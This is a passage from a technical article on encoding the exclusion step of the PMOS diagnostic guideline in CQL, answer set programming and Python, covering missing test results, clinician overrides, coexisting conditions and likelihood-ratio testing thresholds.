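  "Polycystic Ovaries" or "Raised AMH"

define "Meets Inclusion Criteria":
  "Adult Rules Apply" and (
    ("Irregular Cycles" and "Androgen Excess")
    or ("Irregular Cycles" and "Ovarian Feature")
    or ("Androgen Excess" and "Ovarian Feature"))
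```

The first line names the library, which is CQL's unit for storing and versioning rules. The next line selects FHIR as the data model, and "context Patient" makes the rules apply to one patient at a time. Each "define" names an expression. "Androgen Excess" is true if the patient has hirsutism or a raised blood result, and "Ovarian Feature" is true if the scan or the AMH test is positive. A fuller version would send conflicting scan and AMH results to a clinician.

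The last definition lists the three possible pairs of features. "Adult Rules Apply" and the individual findings need separate definitions, which would contain the thresholds and the requests for data. Listing the pairs takes more code than counting positive features, but it handles missing tests better. CQL's "and" and "or" return "unknown" for all 13 undecided combinations, whereas a simple count would return "no".

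In answer set programming, the author writes facts and rules, and a logic engine called a solver works out what follows from them. The order of the rules doesn't matter.

```
feature(P, cycles)    :- irregular_cycles(P).
feature(P, androgens) :- hirsutism(P).
feature(P, androgens) :- raised_blood_androgens(P).
feature(P, ovaries)   :- polycystic_ovaries(P).
feature(P, ovaries)   :- raised_amh(P).
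meets_inclusion(P)    :- adult_rules_apply(P),
                         #count{F : feature(P, F)} >= 2.
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and P stands for any patient. The first rule gives a patient the "cycles" feature if she has irregular cycles. Either of the next two rules is enough to give her the androgen feature, and either of the two after that is enough to give her the ovarian feature. The final rule requires at least two different features. A woman with both hirsutism and raised testosterone still has only one feature, because the engine counts "androgens" once.

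Exceptions are easy to add. If the encoder puts "not within_8_years(P)" at the end of both ovarian rules, the ovaries stop counting for girls within eight years of their first period. That leaves only two features, so requiring two also produces the adolescent rule, and the encoder can drop the adult condition. This is dangerous when data are missing, because "not" here means that the engine cannot prove the statement. If the date of a girl's first period is missing, the program will count her ovaries as if she were an adult.

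The table sets out how the formal languages meet the needs of a guideline such as the one for PMOS.

| Need | Arden Syntax | Task networks | CQL | Answer set programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on a new result | Built in | Trigger conditions in PROforma | Needs a wrapper such as PlanDefinition | Needs a surrounding program |
| Ordered tasks | Modules can call one another | Built in | Needs a wrapper | Possible, with numbered time steps |
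| Time limits | Durations and delayed starts | Most detailed in Asbru | Detailed comparison of dates and intervals | Dates must become whole numbers |
| Parallel tasks | Separate modules | Built in | Needs a wrapper | Possible, with numbered time steps |
| Counting | Counts items in a list | Logical expressions | Counts, or pairs as above | Built in |
| Exceptions | If-then-else | Preconditions and abort conditions | "And not" | Built in |
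| Unknown values | Null values and degrees of truth | Varies by language | Three-valued logic | Separate signs for "false" and "not known" |

### Program code and questions in ordinary language

An ordinary programming language can do everything in the table, because a programmer can write whatever is missing. In Python, the core of the PMOS rule is one line that adds three true-or-false values and checks whether the total is at least two. But the freedom to write anything makes the program harder to inspect, since the data it needs and the order of its steps may be spread over many files. A programmer who stores an untested feature as "false" also makes a medical decision that clinicians may never notice.

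At the other extreme, an encoder can write the guideline as questions in plain English for a language model to follow:

1. Does the patient have irregular cycles? If yes, go to question 2. If no, go to question 3.
2. Does she have hirsutism or raised blood androgens? If yes, she meets the criteria. If no, go to question 4.
3. Does she have hirsutism or raised blood androgens? If yes, go to question 4. If no, she does not meet the criteria.
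4. Does she have polycystic ovaries or a raised AMH level? If yes, she meets the criteria. If no, she does not.

These questions cover all eight combinations in the adult decision table, and a doctor can review them without training. A language model may skip a question or follow the wrong branch, so it is safer for ordinary software to store the tree, choose each question, and give the model one at a time. The model can still answer a question wrongly.

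### Readers, engines and mechanical checks

The choice also depends on who has to read the rules, what software the clinic has and how much of the checking a computer can do.

| Form | Who can read it | What it runs on | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden Syntax | Clinicians with some training | An Arden engine, which some record systems include | Grammar, but not the meaning of local data references |
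| Task networks | Clinicians can follow the diagrams, but often not the conditions | Mainly research software, with a few commercial engines | Dead ends and contradictions, given a precise definition of the language |
| CQL with FHIR | Clinicians with some training | A CQL engine connected to FHIR data | Grammar, data types and the list of data a rule needs |
| Answer set programming | Programmers and logicians | A solver, plus a program that turns records into facts | Every combination of findings, including contradictory results |
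| Program code | Programmers | Almost any computer | Whatever the programmers write tests for |
| Question tree | Anyone | A language model, preferably under the control of ordinary software | Missing branches, but not whether the model answers correctly |

The choice of language can also involve a trade-off between speed and ease of sharing. One study in the review by Altammami and colleagues found that production rules, the if-then rules that many rule engines use, ran fastest, while ontologies, formal descriptions of concepts and their relationships, were better for sharing knowledge.

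For PMOS, CQL is a sensible default for the criteria because hospitals can reuse the rules and many already have FHIR data. PlanDefinition can hold the order of the tests. A copy of the rule in answer set programming would let a solver search for combinations that the CQL version handles wrongly.

However, each extra version adds a translation. Sutton and colleagues recommend that the model that clinicians discuss have the same structure as the one the computer runs, and ideally the same language. Their team had trouble producing clear explanations because the steps in its diagrams did not match the decisions in the PROforma program.

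## Writing the exclusion step

The inclusion rule in CQL or answer set programming shows only that a woman has the findings of PMOS. The program must also rule out other causes before it can confirm the diagnosis. Guidelines word this requirement in several ways, and the wording affects how the encoder writes the exclusion step.

### Named lists

Most of the PMOS guideline's exclusion clause is a list of the main alternative diagnoses. However, the context statement requires three blood tests, while MCHRI's flow chart has four. *Recent advances in polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome, formerly polycystic ovary syndrome* (Forslund, Melin and colleagues, 2026) helps to settle the difference by separating the conditions doctors should routinely exclude from those they should exclude depending on the patient's symptoms and history.

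| Alternative condition | When it applies | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid dysfunction | Every patient | TSH |
| Hyperprolactinaemia | Every patient | Prolactin |
| Non-classic congenital adrenal hyperplasia | Every patient | 17-hydroxyprogesterone |
| Primary ovarian insufficiency (early failure of the ovaries) | Every patient | FSH |
| Hypothalamic amenorrhoea (periods stop because the brain's signal is too weak) | Every patient | History of weight loss or heavy exercise, with hormone tests |
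| Pregnancy | When appropriate | Pregnancy test |
| Cushing's syndrome, androgen-producing tumours, drugs that raise androgens | When the presentation suggests them | Further investigation |

Three of the review's six authors also wrote the guideline, which is a good reason to make FSH compulsory. The list is still not quite complete, because MCHRI ends its examples of further causes with "etc", which a program can't carry out.

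A list can also vary with the patient. In *Diagnosis of multiple sclerosis*, Montalban, Lebrun-Frenay and colleagues (2025) strongly recommend an antibody test for a similar disease in children under 12 who have a first attack. For patients 12 and older, they recommend it only if the symptoms are unusual for multiple sclerosis or suggest the other disease. The program therefore has to work out each patient's list before checking whether every item is done.

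### Open clauses

Other criteria refer to alternatives without naming them. Almost every definition in the International Classification of Headache Disorders (ICHD-3) ends with "Not better accounted for by another ICHD-3 diagnosis". ICHD-3's *How to use the classification* explains this criterion as a reminder to consider other diagnoses, and above all to check whether another disorder is causing the headache. Even an obvious cause may be wrong. For example, a headache that begins with a stroke may come from a tear in an artery that also caused the stroke.

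Montalban and colleagues use a similar clause, "no better explanation", for multiple sclerosis. Many criteria sets in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, also end with a clause like this.

An open clause also sets a different standard from a list. The PMOS guideline requires doctors to rule out thyroid disease, whereas "no better explanation" requires them only to compare diagnoses. A doctor can diagnose migraine without ruling out every other headache disorder, as long as none fits better. An encoder who turns "no better explanation" into "every alternative excluded" makes the criterion stricter than it was meant to be.

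### Attribution of single findings

The 2019 criteria for systemic lupus erythematosus apply the exclusion to each finding before the points are added up. Earlier versions listed separate exceptions for individual findings. In the 2012 version, for example, a low platelet count didn't count if drugs or certain other diseases explained it. *New Criteria for Lupus* (Aringer, Leuchten and Johnson, 2020) reports that these lists were already long and would have been much longer if they were close to complete. The 2019 criteria replaced them with a single attribution rule, under which a finding counts only if no other explanation is more likely.

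Suppose a patient with the required antibody has joint involvement (6 points), a low white cell count (3 points) and fever (2 points). Her total of 11 meets the threshold of 10. If an infection is the more likely cause of the fever, those 2 points don't count, so she has 9 and no longer qualifies. A program can do the arithmetic, but it needs a doctor's judgement about the fever first. The developers discussed how to define an adequate search for infection, then left this to the general rule.

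The multiple sclerosis criteria use an open clause for single findings as well as for the whole diagnosis. They usually require typical damage in at least two of five places in the nervous system. One of these is the optic nerve, which counts only if nothing else better explains the damage there. An encoder has to write separate checks for the finding and the diagnosis, because a patient can pass one and fail the other.

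### Precedence between diagnoses

If every diagnosis has an open exclusion clause, the definitions become circular. A program that accepts migraine only after ruling out tension-type headache, and tension-type headache only after ruling out migraine, can never confirm either. In answer set programming, the rules "A unless B" and "B unless A" produce two solutions, one with each diagnosis, and the rules give no reason to prefer either.

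Precedence rules resolve some of these circular exclusions. In ICHD-3, a diagnosis whose criteria are all met takes priority over a "probable" diagnosis, whose criteria are nearly met. If a patient's headaches fit both probable migraine and infrequent tension-type headache, the doctor records the tension-type headache. A new headache that begins close to the onset of a disorder known to cause headaches counts as secondary to that disorder, even if it looks exactly like migraine.

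Precedence does not settle every case. If one headache meets two full sets of criteria, the classification directs doctors to use all other available information, such as family history and the effect of drugs. A program should then return both diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor.

*MENTALBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on psychiatric diagnosis, encodes the exclusion step well. Its encoding covers 23 DSM-5 disorders and has 87 entries for telling one disorder from another. Each entry contains the condition that triggers the comparison, the key difference and the rule that decides between the two. For example, to distinguish schizoaffective disorder from major depression, a clinician must know whether psychotic symptoms persist independently for at least two weeks. If the case description lacks that fact, the correct answer is that both diagnoses remain possible.

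### Dangerous causes first

Some findings, which doctors call red flags, suggest a dangerous cause and should change the order of the diagnostic steps. Monash University's *International Evidence-based Guideline for the assessment and management of polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome* (2026) lists very high androgen levels, rapidly worsening symptoms and overt virilisation, meaning marked masculine changes such as a deeper voice. Overt virilisation is not consistent with PMOS. MCHRI adds that new, severe or worsening androgen excess after menopause should be investigated for tumours and ovarian hyperthecosis, in which the ovaries overproduce androgens.

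A red flag must add alternative diagnoses to the patient's list even when she doesn't meet the inclusion criteria for PMOS. Joham and colleagues report the case of a 54-year-old woman whose hair growth had worsened over 18 months. She had a hirsutism score of 19 and a testosterone level of 5.5 nmol/L, against an upper limit of 1.7. Her cycles had been regular until a hysterectomy about ten years earlier and her ovaries did not look polycystic, so she had only one of the three features. A program that checked for other causes only after the inclusion criteria were met would have returned "criteria not met" and stopped. Her doctors kept investigating and found that both ovaries were producing too much testosterone.

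The red-flag check should therefore run first and for every patient. NHS Pathways, the software that call handlers use to triage patients on England's 111 telephone line, follows the same principle.

### Status values and verdicts

For a condition with a named list, such as PMOS, the whole rule fits on one line.

```
confirmed(p)  ⇔  inclusion(p)  ∧  ∀a ∈ L(p): status(p, a) = excluded
```

Here *p* is the patient and *L(p)* is the list of alternative conditions that apply to her. The sign "∀a" means "for every alternative *a*". The diagnosis is confirmed only if she meets the inclusion criteria and every alternative on her list has the status "excluded".

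The program gives each alternative one of four status values.

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | The evidence is good enough to rule the condition out | Normal TSH |
| Present | The patient has the condition | Confirmed underactive thyroid |
| Inconclusive | Someone did the test, but the result doesn't settle the question | Raised 17-hydroxyprogesterone in a sample from after ovulation, when the level can be misleadingly high |
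| Not tested | The record contains no usable result | No prolactin measurement |

How much evidence is enough is a separate medical decision for each alternative. Once the statuses are set, the program runs the following checks in order and stops at the first that applies.

| Order | Check | Verdict | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any alternative is present | Another condition found | Treat it, then reassess |
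| 2 | The patient fails the inclusion criteria | Criteria not met | Stop, or set a review date for an adolescent at risk |
| 3 | An inclusion finding is still undecided, or any alternative is not tested | Waiting for tests | Request the missing tests |
| 4 | Any alternative is inconclusive | Inconclusive | Repeat the test or refer the patient |
| 5 | The patient meets the inclusion criteria and every alternative is excluded | Confirmed | Record the diagnosis |

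The last check lists its conditions explicitly because "confirmed" must never be the default. If a programmer wrote it as "in all other cases", a misspelt status would confirm the diagnosis. Anything that meets the conditions of none of the five checks should produce an error message.

With four alternatives, each with four possible statuses, a patient who meets the inclusion criteria can have 256 combinations of results. Only one leads to "confirmed", while 175 lead to "another condition found", 65 to "waiting for tests" and 15 to "inconclusive". A test program can check all 256 in less than a second.

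"Waiting for tests" and "inconclusive" describe the state of the investigation, not weaker grades of diagnosis. As Forslund and colleagues point out, the guideline does not distinguish possible, probable and definite PMOS. The program should keep PMOS off the patient's list of diagnoses until the verdict is "confirmed", because other software may otherwise treat a suspected diagnosis as confirmed.

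The case reports by Joham and colleagues show how a strict workflow would differ from ordinary practice. The table applies the four routine blood tests to five of their patients.

| Patient | Findings | Exclusion results in the published account | Workflow's verdict | Doctors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 23 with unwanted hair | Hirsutism, polycystic ovaries, no ovulation | TSH, prolactin and 17-hydroxyprogesterone normal | Waiting for tests (FSH) | PMOS |
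| Woman of 21 with infrequent periods | Infrequent periods, raised AMH | Thyroid tests and FSH normal | Waiting for tests (prolactin, 17-hydroxyprogesterone) | PMOS |
| Woman of 27 with unwanted hair | Hirsutism, polycystic ovaries | FSH and cortisol normal | Waiting for tests (TSH, prolactin, 17-hydroxyprogesterone) | PMOS |
| Dance instructor of 23 without periods | Normal androgens and ovaries | FSH undetectable | Another condition found | Hypothalamic hypogonadism |
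| Woman of 54 with worsening hair growth | Hirsutism, very high testosterone | Both ovaries overproducing testosterone | Another condition found | Probably ovarian hyperthecosis |

The doctors may have done tests that the short accounts leave out, but a program could not have confirmed any of the first three diagnoses from the accounts alone. The first patient would have passed if the encoder had required three tests instead of four, so the disagreement over FSH affects who gets a diagnosis.

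### Missing results and two kinds of "not"

A dangerous mistake in an exclusion step is to treat a missing test result as normal. Two-valued logic makes this mistake easy because every statement has to be true or false. Three-valued logic adds "unknown". An "or" statement is true if any part is true and false only if every part is false. An "and" statement is false if any part is false and true only if every part is true. In all other cases the result is unknown, and negating an unknown statement also gives unknown.

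The table applies these rules to two alternatives.

| Thyroid dysfunction | Excess prolactin | Either one present | Both excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | True |
| False | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| True | Unknown | True | False |

The second row shows a patient with a normal TSH and no prolactin test. Three-valued logic correctly leaves her case open, but it treats both "not tested" and "inconclusive" as unknown. The workflow also needs the four status values so that it can order a test that hasn't been done, and repeat an inconclusive one or refer the patient.

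Many programming languages don't protect the encoder in this way. In Python, a lookup that finds nothing can return the special value None, and "not None" is true.

```
thyroid_dysfunction = record.get("thyroid_dysfunction")  # no test: None
thyroid_excluded = not thyroid_dysfunction               # True
```

These two lines treat a woman who never had a thyroid test as having no thyroid problem. The output doesn't show the mistake, because it is the same as for a patient with a normal result. Storing the missing test as "false" has the same effect. In an inclusion rule, a wrong "false" can only withhold a diagnosis, but under "not" it helps to confirm one.

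CQL's logic has three values (true, false and unknown), but a guideline encoded in CQL can still treat an untested alternative as excluded. "Exists" returns false when a search finds no records, so a "not exists" check for a diagnosis of thyroid disease returns true for a patient nobody has tested. CQL's AllTrue function ignores unknown values, so if an encoder uses it to check that every alternative is excluded, it returns true when one is excluded and the other three are unknown.

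It is safer to assign the status explicitly.

```
define "Thyroid Status":
  case
    when "Thyroid Dysfunction Confirmed" then 'present'
    when "Latest Valid TSH" is null then 'not tested'
    when "TSH Rules Out Dysfunction" then 'excluded'
    else 'inconclusive'
  end
```

In CQL, "null" means unknown. The program returns "excluded" only when a condition that requires a result is met, and it returns "inconclusive" for any case the encoder didn't foresee.

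Answer set programming has separate signs for the two meanings of "not". Strong negation, written with a minus sign, means that a statement is known to be false. Negation as failure, written "not", means only that the engine can't show that the statement is true. The following two rules look alike but have different effects.

```
% Unsafe: no evidence of disease counts as exclusion
excluded(P, thyroid) :- patient(P), not thyroid_dysfunction(P).

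% Safe: only evidence of absence counts
excluded(P, thyroid) :- -thyroid_dysfunction(P).
```

Negation as failure is still useful elsewhere in the same program.

```
unresolved(P) :- meets_inclusion(P), required(A), not excluded(P, A).
confirmed(P)  :- meets_inclusion(P), not unresolved(P).
```

The first of these rules marks a patient as unresolved unless the engine can show that every required alternative is excluded, so a missing result blocks the diagnosis. The encoder can therefore apply "not" to the exclusion but should never apply it to the disease.

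If the list of required alternatives is empty, perhaps because a file failed to load, the program never marks a patient as unresolved and gives the diagnosis to everyone who meets the inclusion criteria. It should not run unless the list contains at least the routine tests.

Turning headache criteria into true-or-false statements raises a related problem. Tension-type headache requires the absence of nausea, but nausea has no bearing on the diagnosis of nummular headache, which affects a small area of the scalp. A single nausea field would not distinguish these two cases, so *Diagnosis through differentiation* (2025) encodes "no nausea" as a separate item from "nausea".

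### Where the step sits and whether it may stop early

MCHRI's flow chart repeats the instruction to exclude other causes on each of the three routes to a PMOS diagnosis. Someone encoding the chart could copy the step three times, but a later update might change only one copy. A single exclusion step that all three routes must pass through is easier to check. Anyone adding a fourth route could then bypass that step only by also changing the final rule.

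Joham and colleagues advise placing this step after the inclusion criteria. This avoids needless blood tests, because a woman with only one feature doesn't have PMOS anyway. Doctors needn't follow this order rigidly. For the first woman in the table, doctors measured TSH and prolactin in the same sample as 17-hydroxyprogesterone for convenience. The program should accept early results and store them until the step that uses them.

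Software often stops evaluating a chain of "and" conditions as soon as one is false. This logic is correct, since one alternative diagnosis is enough to prevent confirmation, but it can miss a second disorder. A program that stopped at a raised TSH might never request the 17-hydroxyprogesterone test, although the patient could have both disorders. The program should finish the routine tests even after it finds another condition.

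Some experts would leave out a test when the disease it detects is uncommon in the patient group. According to Palomba, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *Polycystic ovary syndrome and thyroid disorder*, the Rotterdam workshop that produced the 2003 criteria for PMOS gave little weight to excluding thyroid disease because few patients had it. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists later recommended a TSH test because thyroid disease is common in women with menstrual disorders. A guideline panel should decide whether to require a test, because an encoder who drops a required one to save money changes the guideline.

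### Closing an open clause

The encoder has to turn a rule that covers "every alternative" into a finite list. A fixed list is the simplest solution and the easiest to test, but it misses anything its authors left out. ICHD-3 partly solves this problem for infections, which can cause headaches in an almost endless number of ways, by naming only the most important and assigning the rest to a catch-all category.

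Software can also generate a list for each patient. A language model that reads the notes might suggest a rare disease that no fixed list includes. But its suggestions may vary between runs, and each one would start as "not tested" and delay the diagnosis. A generated list should therefore only add to the fixed one, and a clinician should decide which suggestions to pursue.

The clinician can also settle the exclusion clause directly by answering a question such as "Does another diagnosis explain these findings better?" This best preserves the clause's original meaning, because it was written for a clinician's judgement. But a busy clinician may click "no" without thinking. The program can reduce this risk by asking which alternatives the clinician considered and storing the answer.

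The ICHD-3 criteria for probable hypnic headache, which wakes people from sleep, require that the headache not meet the criteria for any other headache disorder and that no other diagnosis account for it better. A program can check the first requirement by running the rules for all the other disorders, but a person still has to judge the second.

When other explanations are more likely, a panel can require stronger positive evidence instead of lengthening the list of alternatives. Montalban and colleagues, for example, strongly recommend extra supporting features, such as a spinal cord lesion or certain antibodies in the spinal fluid, for diagnosing multiple sclerosis in people who first show signs of it at 50 or older, or who have vascular disease or significant vascular risk factors.

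Some encodings leave out the open clause. *Diagnosis through differentiation* reduces the diagnosis of primary headaches, those without an underlying cause, to 15 questions. The method works only if a doctor has already ruled out secondary headaches, which is the harder and more dangerous part. The 15 questions alone would give a primary headache diagnosis even for a patient with a brain tumour.

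For PMOS, a fixed list with one extra entry called "other causes" is a sensible compromise. The entry starts as "not tested", and only a clinician can change it to "excluded". This turns MCHRI's "etc" into a step that the program can't skip. MAPIS, an AI system for diagnosing the condition, is also built around a separate exclusion step.

### Who may override the step

Monash University states that its guideline does not override a health professional's clinical judgement, so a program that doctors couldn't overrule would have more authority than the guideline itself. But if anyone can dismiss an exclusion step with one click, the step is no longer required.

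An override should add the doctor's diagnosis to the record without altering the program's findings. If a doctor diagnoses PMOS without a prolactin test, the prolactin entry stays "not tested" and the verdict stays "waiting for tests". The record also shows the doctor's name, the date, the diagnosis and the reason. The next clinician can then see that nobody checked prolactin. If a high prolactin result arrives later, the program should alert the doctor and reopen the case.

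Only a clinician entitled to make the diagnosis should have this power. A language model that drafts notes or collects results should not be able to mark an alternative diagnosis as "excluded" on its own, because a confidently worded summary could then replace a blood test.

A doctor may appear to override an exclusion step when the required result already exists. If a patient had a normal TSH at another clinic last month, the doctor should enter that result with its source, and the program can judge it like any other. If a patient refuses a test, however, the alternative cause remains untested, and the doctor has to decide whether to make the diagnosis anyway.

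Clinicians also need to be able to stop the program from confirming a diagnosis. A doctor who notices signs of Cushing's syndrome, for example, should be able to add the syndrome to the patient's list of causes to rule out at any time. This kind of override needs fewer restrictions because it leads to at most some delay and another test.

The clinic should also count the overrides. If doctors skip the FSH test for most patients, either they have good reasons that the panel should hear about or they are missing cases of early ovarian failure. The clinic can't tell which from the count alone, but it will know which step to investigate.

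### When two conditions coexist

A rule that permanently rejects PMOS whenever it finds another condition would be wrong, because a woman can have both. Palomba and colleagues note that under a strict exclusion rule, no woman diagnosed with PMOS should have an overactive or underactive thyroid. Yet thyroid disorders seem to be more common in these women than in others. In a meta-analysis of 13 studies, 26% of 1,210 women with PMOS had autoimmune thyroiditis, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid, compared with 9.7% of 987 healthy women. An earlier meta-analysis of six studies found rates of 22.8% and 5.7%. However, a Korean comparison of 553 women found no difference.

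These figures also show why the encoder must define the alternative precisely. Autoimmune thyroiditis often begins with a period of normal hormone levels, when a woman has a thyroid disease but no hormone disturbance that would explain irregular cycles. The guideline's context statement refers to "thyroid disease", measured by TSH, while Forslund and colleagues use "thyroid dysfunction". The second term is better for a program because it matches what the test measures.

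If the program finds thyroid dysfunction, the right course is to treat it and then reassess the patient:

1. The program sets the thyroid status to "present" and returns "another condition found". It keeps the PMOS findings and marks them as dating from before treatment.
2. The doctor treats the thyroid problem, while the other exclusion tests continue.
3. When a new TSH result is normal, the thyroid status changes to "excluded", and the program requests a fresh assessment of the PMOS features.
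4. The program applies the inclusion rule to the new findings. If the irregular cycles have gone, the patient may no longer meet the criteria. If two features remain, the diagnosis can go ahead.

The program has to check the current thyroid result here, not the diagnosis list. A woman who has taken thyroid tablets for ten years still has "hypothyroidism" in her record, but her hormone levels may be normal. A rule that searched for the diagnosis code would permanently exclude her from a PMOS diagnosis.

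Reassessing the patient after thyroid treatment is closer to the PMOS guideline than borrowing the lupus approach, which would discount only the findings that thyroid disease can explain. Under that approach, a woman with hirsutism, polycystic ovaries and irregular cycles could be diagnosed at once, because the first two features would still count. The PMOS panel never approved such a rule, and it is risky because the thyroid may affect more than the cycle. Palomba and colleagues cite experiments in which rats developed larger ovaries after researchers removed their thyroids.

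Reassessment may take only weeks if a new cycle lasts more than 35 days, but it can take a year to establish that a patient has fewer than eight cycles a year. The program should set a review date and show the PMOS question as open until then.

This procedure works only for conditions that treatment can correct. Non-classic congenital adrenal hyperplasia is inherited, so its status will never change from "present" to "excluded". The guideline's context statement has no rule for a woman who might have both that disorder and PMOS, so the program should refer her to a specialist.

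Under the ICHD-3 headache classification, doctors should record both diagnoses if an existing migraine becomes much worse, usually at least twice as frequent or severe, close to the onset of another disorder that can cause headaches. The lupus criteria also allow for patients who have both lupus and rheumatoid arthritis.

A second condition may appear after the diagnosis. In a Danish study of 18,476 women with PMOS, the risk of developing thyroid disease was about two and a half times that of women of the same age without it. MCHRI regards a PMOS diagnosis as enduring, so a thyroid disorder that develops years later should not cancel it. Montalban and colleagues, by contrast, advise doctors to reassess a multiple sclerosis diagnosis periodically. The encoder should therefore record, for each condition, whether a new finding should lead doctors to reassess the old diagnosis or only add another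 one.

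## Deciding when an alternative has been ruled out

The exclusion step marks an alternative condition as "excluded" when the evidence against it is strong enough. A test result almost never brings the probability of a disease down to zero, so someone has to decide how small a remaining chance is acceptable. That decision depends partly on arithmetic and partly on a judgement about how much a missed disease would harm the patient.

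### What a normal result does to the odds

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who get an abnormal result. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease who get a normal one.

Nakhleh, Saiegh and colleagues (2023), in *Screening for non-classic congenital adrenal hyperplasia in women*, evaluated screening with 17-hydroxyprogesterone, the hormone doctors check to rule out this adrenal disorder. They used the records of 2,409 women in an Israeli health organisation who had all had a stimulation test, in which a doctor injects a synthetic hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands and measures 17-hydroxyprogesterone an hour later. They counted a woman as having the disorder if her level after the injection exceeded 30 nmol/L.

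For 1,564 of the women, the laboratory used an older method called radioimmunoassay. The best cut-off for the ordinary blood test, taken before the injection, was 6.1 nmol/L, almost the same as the 6 nmol/L in current recommendations. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Blood test before the injection | Has the disorder | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 69 | 124 |
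| Normal | 5 | 1,366 |

The sensitivity is 69 out of 74, or 93.2%, and the specificity is 1,366 out of 1,490, or 91.7%.

The negative likelihood ratio combines a test's sensitivity and specificity to measure how much a normal result lowers the odds of disease. The odds are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that they don't.

```
negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity
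odds = probability / (1 − probability)
odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio
```

Here the ratio is 0.068 / 0.917, or about 0.074. The disorder affected 4.7% of the women, which gives odds of 0.050 before the test. Multiplying by 0.074 gives odds of 0.0037, so a woman with a normal result still has a 0.37% chance of the disorder, or about 1 in 270.

The table gives the same answer directly, as 5 women out of 1,371, but the formula also works for women with a different starting risk. The position statement *Nonclassic congenital adrenal hyperplasia due to 21-hydroxylase deficiency in women* (2024) reports that the disorder affects 1% to 10% of women with androgen excess, depending on ethnicity. After a normal result, the chance of having the disorder is about 1 in 1,300 at the lower end of that range and 1 in 120 at the upper end.

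The answer depends even more on which study's accuracy figures the encoder uses. Nakhleh and colleagues cite a study of 343 Polish patients by Domagala and colleagues that found a much lower sensitivity. *Timing of 17-hydroxyprogesterone measurement during the standard-dose Synacthen test in pediatric patients* examines 150 children and compares its results with those of two other studies from Turkey. The last column below applies each study's figures to a woman with a 5% chance of the disorder before the test.

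| Study | Cut-off (nmol/L) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Negative likelihood ratio | Chance left after a normal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakhleh and colleagues, radioimmunoassay | 6.1 | 93.2% | 91.7% | 0.07 | 0.4% |
| Nakhleh and colleagues, newer method (ELISA) | 8.2 | 93.7% | 92.3% | 0.07 | 0.4% |
| Domagala and colleagues, ELISA | 8.4 | 77.2% | 91.3% | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| *Timing of 17-hydroxyprogesterone measurement*, children | 6.1 | 93.1% | 68.6% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
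| Cengiz and colleagues | 9.7 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.48 | 2.5% |
| Sahmay and colleagues | 6.8 | 50.4% | 84% | 0.59 | 3.0% |

Given the figures from Sahmay and colleagues, a normal result barely changes the probability of the condition being tested for. The studies differ in their patients and laboratory methods, so an encoder should look for one whose patients and methods resemble the clinic's, and record which study was used.

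The stimulation test is also imperfect. Nakhleh and colleagues cite a study in which genetic testing confirmed the disorder in only 5 of 21 women whose level had reached 30 nmol/L, so some of their own 137 cases may be false positives.

Genetic testing gives a firmer answer. Chagas, Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *Genotype-refined 17OHP cut-offs diagnosing nonclassical CAH due to 21OH deficiency in children*, studied 203 children who had developed pubic hair early and genetically confirmed nonclassical CAH in 32 of them. A 17OHP cut-off of 3.6 nmol/L caught all 32 but also flagged 16% of the other children. Raising it to 5.1 gave 97% sensitivity and 91% specificity. A cut-off of 12.4 produced no false positives but missed a quarter of the cases. Because the study had only 32 cases, the true sensitivity at the lowest cut-off could plausibly be as low as 89%.

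Chagas and colleagues suggest using two cut-offs, one to screen and one to diagnose, and reserving the stimulation test for children whose levels fall in between. This fits the workflow's status values well. A level below the lower cut-off means "excluded", a level above the upper one means "present", and a level in between is "inconclusive" until the patient has had the stimulation test. For adults, the recommended range for ordering the test is 6 to 30 nmol/L.

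### When to stop testing

A woman with a normal result could still have the stimulation test, which would catch most of the remaining cases. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, calculated two probability thresholds for deciding whether further testing is worthwhile. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth doing only between the two.

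An exclusion step mainly needs the testing threshold. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

```
testing threshold = ((1 − Sp) × L + T) / ((1 − Sp) × L + Se × B)
```

Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of the test being considered. B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, L is the loss from treating someone who doesn't, and T is the cost and harm of the test.

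In the children studied by Chagas and colleagues, the stimulation test perfectly separated those with the disorder from those without it. If sensitivity and specificity are both 1, the formula simplifies to T divided by B. If, for illustration, finding one case is worth 100 times the burden of one stimulation test, the threshold is 1%. A woman with a 0.37% chance of the disorder is below it, so the program can mark the disorder as excluded. With the accuracy figures from Domagala and colleagues, a woman who started with a 5% chance would still have a 1.3% chance and would need the stimulation test.

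A guideline panel can settle the same question without algebra by judging whether doctors would have to do too many tests to find one case. At a probability of 0.37%, they would have to do about 270 stimulation tests.

Panels rarely publish such a number. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to set the related threshold for starting treatment, which also varies with how individual doctors and patients weigh risks and benefits. A program should apply a cut-off that clinicians have approved and let the doctor order further tests, rather than recalculate the threshold for each patient from values its programmer made up.

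Sometimes a result the doctor already has can lower the remaining chance of the disorder. In Nakhleh and colleagues' data, none of the women with both a normal 17-hydroxyprogesterone level and a ratio of the hormones LH to FSH above 2 had the disorder. However, only nine women in the study had the disorder despite a normal 17-hydroxyprogesterone level, so this finding rests on very few cases.

The chances of having missed each alternative also add up. If each of four conditions has a 0.4% chance of having been missed, the chance that at least one was missed is about 1.6%. A panel that approves each cut-off separately may not notice the total.

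### What long lists cost

Adding conditions to the list makes doctors less likely to miss one but produces more false alarms. Laboratories usually set a test's reference range to cover 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in 20 has an abnormal result. Böttcher and Felder show that when one positive result is enough to make the combined result positive, the specificities multiply. For *n* independent tests with a specificity of 95%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

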